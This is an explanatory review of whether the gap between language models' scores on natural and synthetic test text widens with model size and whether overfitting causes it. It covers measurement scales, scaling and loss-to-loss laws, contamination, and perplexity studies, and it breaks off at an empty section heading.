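# Do larger language models lose more when moved from natural to synthetic text, and is overfitting the cause?

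## What the question asks

Language models are programs that learn to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. They learn mostly from natural text, which people wrote and developers collect from the web. Researchers often test them on synthetic text, which can be sentences that a program assembles from a pattern, existing passages with a word or a number changed, or passages that another language model wrote. A model may score lower on synthetic text than on natural text for the same task. The question is whether that difference grows as models get larger and, if it does, whether the cause is overfitting, which here means that larger models have fitted the peculiarities of web text too closely.

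### An example from Chinese grammar

The Mandarin reflexive *ziji* means "self", carries no mark of gender or person, and must refer to something animate. Yang (2025), in *Language Models at the Syntax-Semantics Interface*, tested language models on this animacy constraint, using sentences from a template and from a corpus. In a template sentence like "He said that this book changed self", "self" has to mean him because a book is not animate. In a corpus sentence like "because he does not yet understand that the plague is threatening self", it has to mean him rather than the plague. For each sentence, Yang made one version that spells out the right reading and one that spells out the wrong reading. An open model passed if it predicted the right version better.

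The models included several sizes of a Chinese GPT-2, an early family of language models, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). All were trained on the same 14 gigabytes of text. Suppose the smallest and largest models are each tested on both kinds of sentence. With invented figures, the small model might get 70% of the corpus items and 60% of the template items right, and the large model 90% and 75%. The natural-synthetic gap, the difference in one model's performance on the two versions of a task, is then 10 points for the small model and 15 for the large one. The large model scores higher on both kinds of item but has a wider gap. It is hard to decide whether a pattern like that should be called overfitting.

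Yang's two sets are not matched item by item. The corpus sentences are longer, and they make the reading explicit by replacing *ziji* with "himself" or "itself", whereas the template items add an "if ... then" clause. Direct evidence would come from testing models of several sizes on natural and synthetic items that differ only in their source. No such study seems to have been published. The available evidence is indirect because it comes from studies that vary only model size, vary only text source, or vary both but use items that also differ in other ways.

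### Scale, natural text and synthetic text

A model's scale can mean its number of parameters, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it was trained on, or the compute used in training. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of work on how performance changes with scale, gives the usual approximation that compute is about six times parameters times tokens. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations to train. The distinction matters here because extra parameters give a model more room to store text, while extra tokens expose it to more web text. If the larger of two models was also trained on more text, comparing them can't show whether parameters or tokens changed the performance gap between natural and synthetic text.

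Natural text is text that people wrote for their own purposes. For example, *UrBLiMP* (2025), a grammar test for Urdu, takes some of its sentences from a collection of about 735 million tokens of web pages, Twitter posts and news. Synthetic text is made for training or testing, and it comes in three kinds.

Templated text is made by filling slots in a sentence frame. For *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), linguists wrote the frames and a program filled them, producing 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs. A minimal pair is two nearly identical sentences of which only one is acceptable, such as "Angela likes Connie" and "Angela like Connie". Templates let the experimenter control exactly what differs, but *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) points out that the sentences often have little structural variety and an implausible meaning.

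Edited text is made by changing existing text. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) takes a sentence from a collection of parsed text, finds the subject and its verb, and changes the ending of one word so that the two no longer agree. This produces a pair of sentences, of which only the unacceptable one is synthetic.

Model-written text is a language model's output, usually in response to a prompt that specifies its style, content and format. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* that language models often score and filter this text too, which adds their own biases.

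Some test items fit none of these descriptions. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian test, has about ten pairs for each construction, written by hand only to serve as test items. Yang's "synthetic" set mixes template sentences with examples from the linguistics literature. The meaning of a claim about synthetic text therefore depends on what the label covers.

Results for one kind of synthetic text may not hold for another, because each kind differs from web text in its own way. For example, the gap between natural and synthetic text could widen with model size on templated sentences but stay flat on model-written passages. A templated sentence may be hard because of the rule it tests or because its words rarely occur together. *TatBLiMP* (2026), a test of Tatar grammar, tries to rule out the second reason by using a real word form and a realistic mistake in each bad sentence. Edited text keeps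 the topic and nearly all the wording of its source, so a model that has memorized the original may favor the unedited version. Model-written text consists of words that some model rated as probable, so other models with similar training may predict it easily. *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation* (2021) recommends machine-generated pairs for studying what a model would itself produce, and treats nonsensical sentences as a test of robustness to improbable input.

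### Loss, perplexity and accuracy

Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the token that actually comes next, so lower is better. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.5 and the following one 0.125, the losses are 0.69 and 2.08, and their average is 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, here 4, which is what a model would get by giving four tokens equal probability each time. Accuracy is the share of items a model gets right. On minimal pairs, a model gets an item right when it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

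Some loss remains however good the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. One common formula, which Li and colleagues take from earlier work, is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to their results. E is the irreducible loss, which neither more parameters nor more data can remove. E depends on the text. A template slot that takes any of ten names with equal chance has an irreducible loss of 2.3 at that one position, while the fixed words around it cost almost nothing once the frame is familiar. A difference in raw loss between natural and synthetic text is thus partly a fact about the texts.

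Accuracy on sentence pairs avoids some of this trouble. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) argues that if both sentences of a pair carry the same message, comparing their probabilities can reveal something about grammar, even when the message is absurd and therefore improbable. Length can still distort the comparison, because a longer sentence has more probabilities to multiply and their product tends to be lower. Yang used perplexity, which averages over tokens, partly for that reason.

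### From distribution shift to overfitting

A distribution shift is a difference between the text a model learned from and the text it is tested on. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, distinguish shifts in the probability of the inputs, p(x), from shifts in the probability of an answer given an input, p(y|x). In the *ziji* example, only the inputs change and the same rule still decides the answer, which is called covariate shift. If the measure is loss, the "answer" is the next token, so a change of wording changes the right answers too. Hupkes and colleagues also describe an "assumed shift", where researchers assume without checking that test and training text differ. This is common with large models because their training text is often not public.

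A shift alone does not explain why a score changes. One possible reason is that the model relies on a surface pattern, a regularity of wording, format or sentence structure that accompanies the answer in the training text but doesn't make it correct. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the question "Where is Paris located?", whose answer is France. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has the same sequence of parts of speech but no meaning. If a model also answers France to that, it may be responding to the sentence's structure.

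Memorisation is narrower and means storing particular passages closely enough to predict or reproduce them. A correct continuation does not prove memorisation. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a training item that asks for 2¹⁰⁰, which a model could also answer by arithmetic. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, imagine an English speaker and a German speaker who both memorise a German paragraph. The English speaker relies more on memory, because the German speaker could have guessed many of the words. By the same reasoning, their measure counts a passage as memorised once the model predicts it better than it ever would have from the rest of the training text alone.

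Contamination means that test items, or near copies of them, are in the training data. It can happen by accident. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a developer's account of training a family of models, lists as sources web pages that quote test items, synthetic data built from test problems, and public datasets that include the test portion. The developers searched for runs of eight matching tokens or words, which misses paraphrases and translations. A natural test sentence from the web is especially at risk, because the page it came from may be in the training data even if the test itself never leaked. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, extend the term to new items whose structure is familiar from training. That case is better treated as a surface pattern, since a search for copies cannot find it.

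Overfitting means fitting features specific to the training text in a way that lowers performance on other text for the same task. *Forking* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical sign as loss that keeps falling on the training text while it rises on held-out text. Developers seldom see this in large models because they train on most passages only once. The claim about synthetic text also needs a comparison other than held-out web text, which shares the peculiarities of the training text. A model could keep improving on held-out web text while relying on patterns that fail elsewhere. Lower performance here means lower than that of a similar model that had not fitted those patterns. In the invented example above, the large model scores 75% on templates and the small model scores 60%. The large model's wider gap between natural and synthetic text does not, alone, show whether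 it would have scored 85% without fitting those patterns.

A model can memorise a passage without overfitting, because it can store the passage and still improve on text it has never seen. For example, its loss on a much-copied software licence might fall from 2.0 to 0.1 while its loss on new documents falls from 2.8 to 2.6. Some writers use the two terms loosely, and Ghosh and colleagues call memorisation a local overfitting to one string. Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, separated the two by timing. They dated overfitting from the first pass through the data at which perplexity on held-out text rose, and measured how much a model had memorised before then. Models did memorise text before they overfitted, so evidence that a large model has stored web pages is not by itself evidence that storing them worsens its performance on synthetic text.

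### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The question is whether a model performs worse on a task when the test text is synthetic rather than natural.

Whether a model can tell synthetic text from natural text is a separate question from how well it performs on each. A model may be good at grammar but poor at detecting synthetic text, or the reverse. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) explains that programs that detect machine-written text face their own distribution shift, because they meet topics and text generators that were absent from their training. The ability to detect synthetic text still matters here because it is a rival explanation for the gap between natural and synthetic scores. If a model recognises a stilted sentence as test material and responds differently for that reason, its score changes even though its grasp of the task does not. If larger models recognise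 such sentences more often, the gap will vary with model size.

Whether training on synthetic text harms a model is a separate question. The usual worry is model collapse, in which models lose skills over generations of training on model output. *BeyondWeb* (2025) studies a more hopeful use, rephrasing web text to look more like the conversations people have with models. Neither topic bears directly on test scores, but changing the training text could help show what causes the gap between scores on natural and synthetic text. An experiment could compare two models that differ only in whether they saw template-like sentences in training. If the gap closes for the model that saw them, unfamiliar form was at least part of the cause.

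### Two explanations and what they predict

On one account, larger models fit the patterns of web text more closely. This account starts from the finding in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) that memorisation grows with a model's capacity. A larger model has room for rarer regularities of wording as well as the common ones a small model learns. These rarer patterns help on natural test text, where they still hold, and help less or not at all on synthetic text. The gap between natural and synthetic scores should therefore widen with the number of parameters, most of all on items where the usual wording points to one answer and the rule to another. If the extra patterns are useless on synthetic text but do not lower the model's score there, the model has not overfitted. If they lead it to wrong answers, they lower its synthetic score,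 and in severe cases synthetic scores fall as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling.

The opposing account is that larger models learn more general rules. One rule about *ziji* covers every sentence that contains the word, whereas each stored wording takes up space. Morris and colleagues mention a model that occupies about 32 gigabytes and was trained on about 7 terabytes of text, some 200 times its own size. Such a model cannot store all of that text and does better to learn what is reusable. Rules carry over to templates, edits and model-written passages, so synthetic scores should catch up with natural ones as models grow. This argument is strongest when training text grows along with the model, because adding parameters while the text stays the same also adds room to store wordings.

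The two accounts can both be right, for instance if a model has learned rules for common constructions and relies on patterns for rare ones. Whether the gap narrows or widens also doesn't decide between them without further checks. The gap can narrow because the natural score is already close to 100% and has little room to rise. It can widen because the natural items leaked into the training data, which raises the natural score without lowering the synthetic one.

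The gap (natural score minus synthetic score) can also start out negative, because synthetic text is sometimes easier. Template sentences can be short and free of distracting words, and *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) notes that model-written text may be cleaner than real writing, which has typos and slang. If the gap goes from −10 to −2 points, the number rises but the difference between the scores shrinks, so a claim that the gap "grows" is ambiguous without the sign.

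## Measuring how the gap changes with model size

Whether the natural-synthetic gap grows with model size can depend on how the gap is measured. Suppose a small model gets 60% of natural items and 50% of synthetic items right, while a large model gets 95% and 88%. By two common measures the gap is larger for the large model, and by two others it is smaller.

| Measure | Small model | Large model | The gap |
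|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in points (natural minus synthetic accuracy) | 10 | 7 | narrows |
| Ratio of accuracies (natural ÷ synthetic) | 1.20 | 1.08 | narrows |
| Ratio of error rates (synthetic ÷ natural) | 1.25 | 2.40 | widens |
| Log-odds gap (natural minus synthetic) | 0.41 | 0.95 | widens |

The log-odds of an accuracy p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), the number of right answers for each wrong one. The small model's accuracies of 60% and 50% have log-odds of 0.41 and 0, a gap of 0.41. The large model's log-odds are 2.94 and 1.99, a gap of 0.95. The large model therefore has the larger gap in log-odds, although its gap in percentage points is smaller. It fails 2.4 times as often on synthetic items as on natural ones, compared with 1.25 times for the small model.

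### Why the verdict can flip

Statisticians call a gap that changes with model size an interaction, because the effect of one factor (text source) depends on the level of another (size). In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) explain why many interactions are artefacts of the scale. In one of their examples, a driver covering 100 km saves 30 minutes by speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h, but only about 14 minutes by speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h. Speed and travel time are both valid scales, but the relationship between them is curved, so equal steps on one are unequal steps on the other.

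Accuracy has the same problem if we want to measure how well a model has learned a rule, because nobody knows what curve relates that to the percentage of right answers. Wagenmakers and colleagues restate a result from 1978: if the lines in a plot of an interaction do not cross, whichever factor is on the horizontal axis, then some rescaling that keeps all scores in order will remove the interaction. The example above meets this condition, because both models do better on natural text and the large model does better on both kinds of text. The gap narrows in points and widens in log-odds, so some blend of those two scales would keep it constant.

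Two patterns hold on any scale that preserves the order of scores. The gap can change sign, for instance because the small model does better on synthetic text and the large model does better on natural text. The two scores can also move in opposite directions as model size increases. If accuracy rises from 70% to 90% on natural items and falls from 60% to 55% on synthetic items, the gap widens on every such scale. Inverse scaling on synthetic text while natural scores rise is therefore much stronger evidence that larger models lose more than a gap that widens while both scores improve.

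For the common case where both scores improve, Shannin and Brumback (2021), in *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification*, offer a quick check. They work with medical risks, but the same algebra applies to accuracies. They prove that if the ratio of accuracies and the ratio of error rates both show a wider gap, or both a narrower one, the difference in points and the odds ratio will show the same. If the two ratios disagree, the conclusion depends on the measure. This happens one time in six with four risks drawn at random. It is probably more frequent with language models, because as both scores approach 100% the ratio of accuracies is pushed towards 1 while the ratio of error rates can keep growing. In the invented *ziji* example from the first section (70% and 60% for the small model, 90% and 75% for the large one), the ratio of accuracies rises from 1.17 to 1.20 and the ratio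 of error rates from 1.33 to 2.5, so all four measures show a wider gap.

Changing the scale can also reverse the result in real data. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) compares models' scores on SQuAD, a well-known reading test, with their scores on four new test sets in the same format. A slope above 1 means that the new score rises faster than the old one, so the gap narrows as models improve. With ordinary percentages, the slopes were 0.92, 1.02, 1.19 and 1.36, so the gap narrowed on three of the four sets. On a probit scale, which replaces each percentage with a position on the bell curve and behaves much like log-odds, the slopes were 0.83, 0.89, 0.84 and 0.95, so the gap widened on all four. The probit lines fitted better on two sets, equally well on one and very slightly worse on the other. The test sets are all natural text and the models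 differed in more than size, so the result is relevant to the choice of scale but provides little evidence about synthetic text.

### Ceilings, floors and what each measure is for

When scores cannot exceed 100%, the gaps between them shrink near the top. Suppose synthetic text lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by exactly one unit for models of every size. A model that scores 73% on natural items then scores 50% on synthetic ones. Successively better models score 88% and 73%, 95% and 88%, and 98% and 95%. The gap falls from 23 points to 15, then 7, then 3, even though the drop in log-odds is the same for every model. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, a psychology article on interactions, lists bounded scales among the situations where an interaction can appear or disappear depending on how the scores are scaled.

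Floors can also distort the gap. On minimal pairs the floor is 50%, the score a model would get by guessing. If the items in the worked example were minimal pairs, the small model's 50% on synthetic text would be no better than chance. Synthetic text might then be slightly or vastly harder for it, and we couldn't tell which from either the 10-point gap or the 0.41 difference in log-odds. A floor can also make the gap seem to grow with model size. Very small models guess on both kinds of text and so show no gap, which then seems to appear with scale once a model is large enough to learn something from natural text. Log-odds do not fix this, since they treat 0% as the floor. The safest comparison uses items on which every model scores well above chance and well below 100% for both kinds of text.

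The right measure depends on the question. The gap in points gives the number of extra failures per hundred items, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to use a model on synthetic input. Ratios of error rates are more informative when errors are rare. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026), which concerns differences in error between groups of people, argues that an absolute difference ignores the baseline: error rates of 51% and 50% are practically the same, with a ratio of 1.02. The same one-point difference between 2% and 1% would mean twice as many errors. But ratios can also make a trivial difference sound alarming, and *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) cites medical editors' advice to give both absolute and relative figures.

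Log-odds are a good measure of whether synthetic text has become harder relative to natural text, because they correct for the compression of accuracy differences near 100%. They also magnify noise there. With 100 items of each kind, a model that misses one natural item and two synthetic ones has an error ratio of 2 and a log-odds gap of 0.70, all because of one extra error. If a paper reports the four raw accuracies and the number of items, readers can compute any of these measures and run a mixed-effects test like those used in studies of mathematics problems.

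### Comparing models at the same natural score

A better test for overfitting than whether the gap grew is to compare models with the same score on natural text and see whether the larger ones score lower on synthetic text. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) studied a similar question for image classifiers in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on data like its training data against its accuracy on shifted data. On a probit scale, the points fell close to a straight line for most pairs of datasets. For one pair that they examined in detail, the line accounted for 99% of the variation, and changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

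A line of this sort gives the expected gap at each level of natural performance. If its slope differs from 1, the gap will change as models improve, even on the probit scale, and this change is not specific to large models. A model that has overfitted its training data more than others with the same natural score should fall below the line.

The method has known exceptions. Miller and colleagues found no clear linear relation for some synthetic shifts, such as adding random noise to images. Models that were 95% accurate on familiar tissue slides ranged from about 50% to 95% on slides from a new hospital. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that for datasets with spurious correlations, the image equivalent of surface patterns, the relation is curved even on a probit scale, but becomes straight when those correlations are absent. A bend in the plot of synthetic against natural scores could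 therefore be a hint that models rely on surface patterns. It would not show that model size is the cause, since models of every size might fall on the same curve.

### Relative scaling laws

Accuracy moves in jumps and stops at 100%, so work on scale more often uses loss. With loss, the gap is the synthetic value minus the natural one. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, propose a way to track the ratio of two losses as models grow. They start from the usual assumption that error falls as a power of scale,

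Error(F) = αF^(−β)

where F is scale (compute, parameters or tokens), α sets the starting level and β the rate of improvement. They write this once for a baseline and once for a "treatment", the text of interest. Let the baseline be natural text and the treatment synthetic text. Dividing one by the other gives

G(F) = (α_synthetic / α_natural) · F^(β_natural − β_synthetic) = γF^Δβ

Here γ is the initial disparity, and Δβ is the natural rate of improvement minus the synthetic rate. If Δβ is negative, the synthetic loss improves faster and the ratio falls. The ratio rises if Δβ is positive and stays constant if Δβ is zero. With Δβ = −0.05, each tenfold increase in scale multiplies the ratio by 0.89, so a ratio of 1.30 drops to 1.16 and then to 1.03.

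As with a gap in points, which text starts out easier matters. If the ratio starts at 0.8, a negative Δβ moves it further from 1, so the relative difference between the two losses grows.

Held and colleagues trained 255 models, 85 on each of three corpora, with training budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. The corpora were permissively licensed text, filtered web pages, and a mixture of web text and synthetic rephrasings. At each budget they tried different splits between parameters and training tokens and used the best one for their main curves, so "scale" in those curves means compute. They interpreted a slope only if a significance test supported its sign.

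In the first comparison, which used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, losses on the different subjects converged. In the models trained on the mixed corpus, loss fell from 2.45 to 1.56 on science and mathematics questions and from 3.16 to about 1.61 on humanities questions, so the ratio between them fell from 1.29 to 1.03. In the models trained on licensed text, humanities loss was initially 29% higher than science loss, but by the end every subject was within 5% of science. Losses converged less in the models trained on the filtered web corpus, where humanities loss was still 12% higher at the largest budget.

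Results for regional varieties of English were less uniform. Relative to American English, the loss on Canadian text improved by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, and Singaporean text stayed roughly level. Nigerian text fell further behind by 0.3 to 0.8 points, and Sri Lankan text by 0.5 to 0.9 points. Across ten regional collections, these rates of change had a correlation of about 0.82 to 0.84 with the number of English-speaking internet users in each place. The models improved in absolute terms on all the varieties, including those that fell further behind American English.

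None of the comparisons was between natural and synthetic test text. The third case study used test questions written by a language model, but it compared groups of those questions with one another. The regional results provide an analogy. If scale helps most with the kinds of text that are common on the web, template sentences might lag as Nigerian English does, because few web pages contain anything like them. The cause would then be the rarity of such sentences in the training text rather than overfitting.

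Held and colleagues also tested parameters and tokens separately. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of tokens fixed shifted the regional gaps much as increasing compute had. Giving a 40-million-parameter model more tokens improved every variety but hardly changed the relative gaps. This fits the suspicion that extra parameters, rather than extra tokens, change the gap, although the shifts were a few percent and the token experiment used one small model. Uneven improvement is common anyway. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of loss across many kinds of text, reports that as models in one family gained parameters, the most improved domain in a source typically improved about twice as much as the least improved one.

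The ratio can be especially misleading for this question because it can rise with scale even when the reducible loss falls equally on both kinds of text. The formula lets the loss fall towards zero, but real text has an irreducible loss, which differs between natural and synthetic text. Suppose a small model has losses of 3.0 on natural and 3.5 on synthetic text, and a model trained with 100 times the compute has losses of 2.0 and 2.5. The difference is 0.5 for both models, yet the ratio rises from 1.17 to 1.25, and a fitted Δβ would be about +0.015. If the irreducible losses are 1.0 and 1.5, the reducible loss fell from 2.0 to 1.0 on both kinds of text. The ratio rises in this example only because the synthetic text is less predictable.

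Held and colleagues prefer the ratio because a small difference in loss can greatly affect what a strong model can do. This is a fair reason when both texts have similar irreducible losses. Web prose and templates may have very different irreducible losses, so a rising or falling ratio between them needs support from the plain difference or from a fit that includes the irreducible terms.

### Loss-to-loss laws

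Loss-to-loss laws include those terms. They leave compute out of the picture and relate a model's loss on one text directly to its loss on another. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models of 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters on six corpora. They found that the losses followed a shifted power law, which in the present notation is

L_y = K(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

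L_x is the loss on natural text, L_y is the same model's loss on synthetic text, and K and κ are constants to fit. E_x is the irreducible loss on natural text. E_y is the loss that an ideal model of the *training* text would still have on synthetic text. It consists of the synthetic text's own unpredictability plus a penalty for training on different text, which remains however good the model gets. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that this penalty is substantial even between corpora that seem similar.

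To see when the gap narrows, write r for L_x − E_x, the part of the natural loss that scale can still remove. Then

L_y − L_x = K·r^κ − r + (E_y − E_x)

As models improve, r shrinks towards zero. The gap shrinks too if the right-hand side increases with r, which requires Kκr^(κ−1) > 1. When κ = 1, the relation is linear and the condition becomes K > 1, which means each unit of improvement on natural text brings more than one unit on synthetic text.

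If E_x = 1.5, E_y = 1.8 and K = 1.2, a model with a natural loss of 3.0 has a synthetic loss of 3.6, and one with a natural loss of 2.0 has a synthetic loss of 2.4, so the gap falls from 0.6 to 0.4. With K = 0.8, the synthetic losses are 3.0 and 2.2, and the gap rises from 0 to 0.2. In both cases the gap approaches 0.3, the difference between the irreducible terms. With K = 0.8, the gap widens even though the synthetic loss keeps falling, so the widening is not evidence that the larger model is worse off than it would have been without its web-specific knowledge.

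If κ is not 1, the trend in the gap can reverse as models grow. With K = 1, κ = 1.1 and irreducible losses that differ by 0.5, the gap is 0.64 when r is 2. It narrows to about 0.47 as r falls to 0.39, then widens back towards 0.5 as r falls further. Two studies of the same family of models could therefore report opposite trends because they tested different sizes. The relative scaling law is the special case where both irreducible losses are zero, and Δβ equals the rate of improvement on natural text times (1 − κ).

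Brandfonbrener and colleagues found values of κ near 1 for many pairs of corpora. The clearest exceptions were models trained on text with little or no code and tested on code. Their curves flattened, meaning further progress on English brought less and less progress on code. On multiple-choice tasks the curves often bent the other way (κ below 1), so later reductions in training loss brought larger improvements on the tasks. They suggest that such tasks may resemble rare parts of the training text, which only larger or longer-trained models learn to fit. Templates could follow either pattern, and no one appears to have fitted a curve for them.

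*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared over 6,000 checkpoints, which are saved copies of models at various stages of training, and changed one factor at a time to see what shifts the line relating their losses. Changing the training corpus produced large shifts. Changing the tokeniser, the component that cuts text into tokens, had a minor effect, as did switching to a very different architecture. Model size, the length of text a model reads at once and the optimiser settings had a negligible effect.

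Two of their models show how strongly training text affects loss. Both used the Llama architecture, had 417 million parameters and had seen about 8 billion tokens, but one was trained on the Pile, a mixture of sources, and the other on C4, a web corpus. Their losses were almost equal (3.32 and 3.29) on a third corpus, made up of educational web pages, but on the Pile they were 2.75 and 4.05. The loss gap between two kinds of text can thus differ by more than 1 across models of the same size and similar general ability.

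The finding on model size counts against the idea that extra parameters by themselves make a model overfit web text. If they did, a large model should have a higher loss on unfamiliar text than a small model trained for longer to reach the same loss on natural text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports a similar pattern across a wide range of tasks. When the composition of the training data was fixed, models with equal loss had similar capabilities, even if they differed in number of parameters, amount of data or architecture.

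This evidence is indirect because the test texts were web corpora and standard benchmarks, not natural and synthetic versions of the same items. It is also hard to reconcile with the regional English result, where adding parameters changed the relative gaps and adding tokens did not. The two results may both be right, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues judged the effect of size from plots without fitted curves, where a drift of one or two percent would be hard to see. A shared line also doesn't rule out overfitting that increases whenever natural loss falls, whatever causes the fall, because every model would still follow the same line.

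Laws of this kind can also fail. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as training loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, it was noisy, stayed flat, changed suddenly, got worse, or went up and down. The choice of reference text also mattered. On CoQA, a question-answering task, one training corpus looked better than another when performance was plotted against loss on web text, but worse when it was plotted against loss on program code. Anyone plotting synthetic loss against natural loss should therefore try more than one natural text and check how well the curve fits the points before relying on it.

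### Perplexity on human and model-written text

Measurements on natural and model-written text exist for models of different sizes, though usually as a by-product of other research. Before studying the effects of training on synthetic data, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, measured the perplexity of two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on answers to the same questions, some written by people and others by various language models. The perplexities below are medians, and the last three rows are calculated from them. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the difference in loss for the smaller model is the logarithm of 7.04 ÷ 2.60.

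| | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on human answers | 7.04 | 5.44 |
| Perplexity on other models' answers | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| Difference in perplexity | 4.44 | 3.33 |
| Difference in loss | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Ratio of losses (human ÷ model-written) | 2.04 | 2.27 |

Both models predicted synthetic text much better than natural text, so the gap has the opposite sign from the one in the worked example. How the gap changes with size again depends on the measure. From 8 to 70 billion parameters, the difference in perplexity shrinks by a quarter and the ratio of losses grows, but the difference in loss barely changes. The difference in loss is the most sensible summary because the very different starting levels affect it least. On their own output, the two models had perplexities of only 1.32 and 1.21.

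The comparison has several flaws as a test of scale. Each Llama scored answers from models in its own size class, so the two Llamas were tested on different synthetic text. The model-written answers were about three times as long as the human ones, which gives a model more context to predict from. The comparison also included only two sizes of Llama.

The way the answers were sampled matters even more. Schaffelder and Gatt used settings that favour probable words and discard the least probable ones. *MAUVE* (2021), a paper on comparing machine and human text, shows that a model's average loss on some text equals the text's irreducible loss (its entropy) plus a term for how far the model's predictions depart from the way the text was produced. These settings lower the irreducible loss, so almost any competent model finds the text easy to predict, however much it has learned about web prose.

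Model-written text is not always easier to predict than human text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) measured models' uncertainty at each step as they generated text. The models' own text became less predictable as it went on, while human text stays about equally predictable throughout. On two of the datasets, this happened at similar rates in small and large models. Adjustments to the basic model reduced the uncertainty but also reduced variety. A researcher can therefore make "synthetic text" easier or harder to predict than natural text by changing a sampling setting.

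Other measurements also show that polished model output is easier to predict than human text, but the size of the advantage varies widely. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) used five older models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters as detectors, on the premise that such models give model-written text a lower perplexity than human text. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) compares people's personal stories with model rewrites of the same stories, so its texts are better matched. Under a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, the originals had a perplexity of 22.8, compared with 17.7 for rewrites by GPT-5.4, 20.7 for those by Claude Sonnet and 21.8 for those by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The corresponding gaps in loss are 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, far below the 1.00 measured with the 8-billion-parameter Llama on unmatched answers. Some of this difference may come from the different scoring models, but it is still a good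 reason to match texts before comparing their losses. Scoring these pairs with several sizes of one model family would come close to the missing experiment for model-written text.

Such an experiment would also have to vary the model that writes the text. *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2023) tested whether machine text is more "locally optimal" than human text under a scoring model, meaning that small changes to the wording make it less probable. Small scoring models showed this difference for text from generators of many sizes. Large ones tended to show it only when the generator was at least as large as they were, and were particularly poor at detecting text from small models. An advantage for synthetic text might therefore shrink as the scoring model grows if a small model wrote the text, but persist if a large one did.

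An older experiment supports this and comes closer than the others to varying model size and text source together. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) compared Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. All were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so differences between them come mainly from parameter count. The researchers looked for text that larger models predict worse. They first tried replacing between 20% and 100% of the tokens in a text with random ones, but perplexity still fell as models grew, even when every token was random. This is probably because larger models adapt better to whatever text they are given, including noise. Perplexity also fell with model size on wrong answers to 74 multiple-choice tasks.

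So being unlike anything on the web was not enough to make larger models do worse on a text. This counts against the simple explanation that larger models fit web text more closely and get worse on everything else. It does not show whether they improved as much on the corrupted text as on the original.

Xia and colleagues then generated text from the 125-million and 30-billion-parameter models. On the 30-billion model's text, perplexity fell with model size, as usual. On the 125-million model's text, it rose modestly. When they chose each word to be one that the small model favoured and the large one did not, perplexity rose clearly with size, both across model sizes not used to generate the text and in a second model family. Loss on human text fell steadily with size while loss on this synthetic text rose, which is one of the two patterns that no change of measurement scale can remove.

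This should still not be called overfitting, because a higher loss on synthetic text can be a sign of better learning. The small models favoured text that was grammatical but odd, such as "Fortunately, it wasn't all that great", where the first word leads a reader to expect good news. A model that has learned more about how people write should assign such a sentence a lower probability. The 1.3-billion-parameter model also got better at predicting this text early in training, then got worse later. Loss is therefore an ambiguous measure on unnatural text. Accuracy on a task with a right answer, such as choosing the acceptable sentence of a pair, does not have this problem.

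## Building natural and synthetic test sets that can be compared

Even accuracy is a fair measure only if the natural and synthetic items differ in the source of their text and in little else. To get such items, a researcher has to keep the task the same, pair the items, match them on length, word frequency and difficulty, have people check them, and measure any remaining difference before testing models. The evidence on these steps is indirect, and some of it comes from comparisons in which a fault in the items looked like an effect of the text's source.

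### Fixing the task

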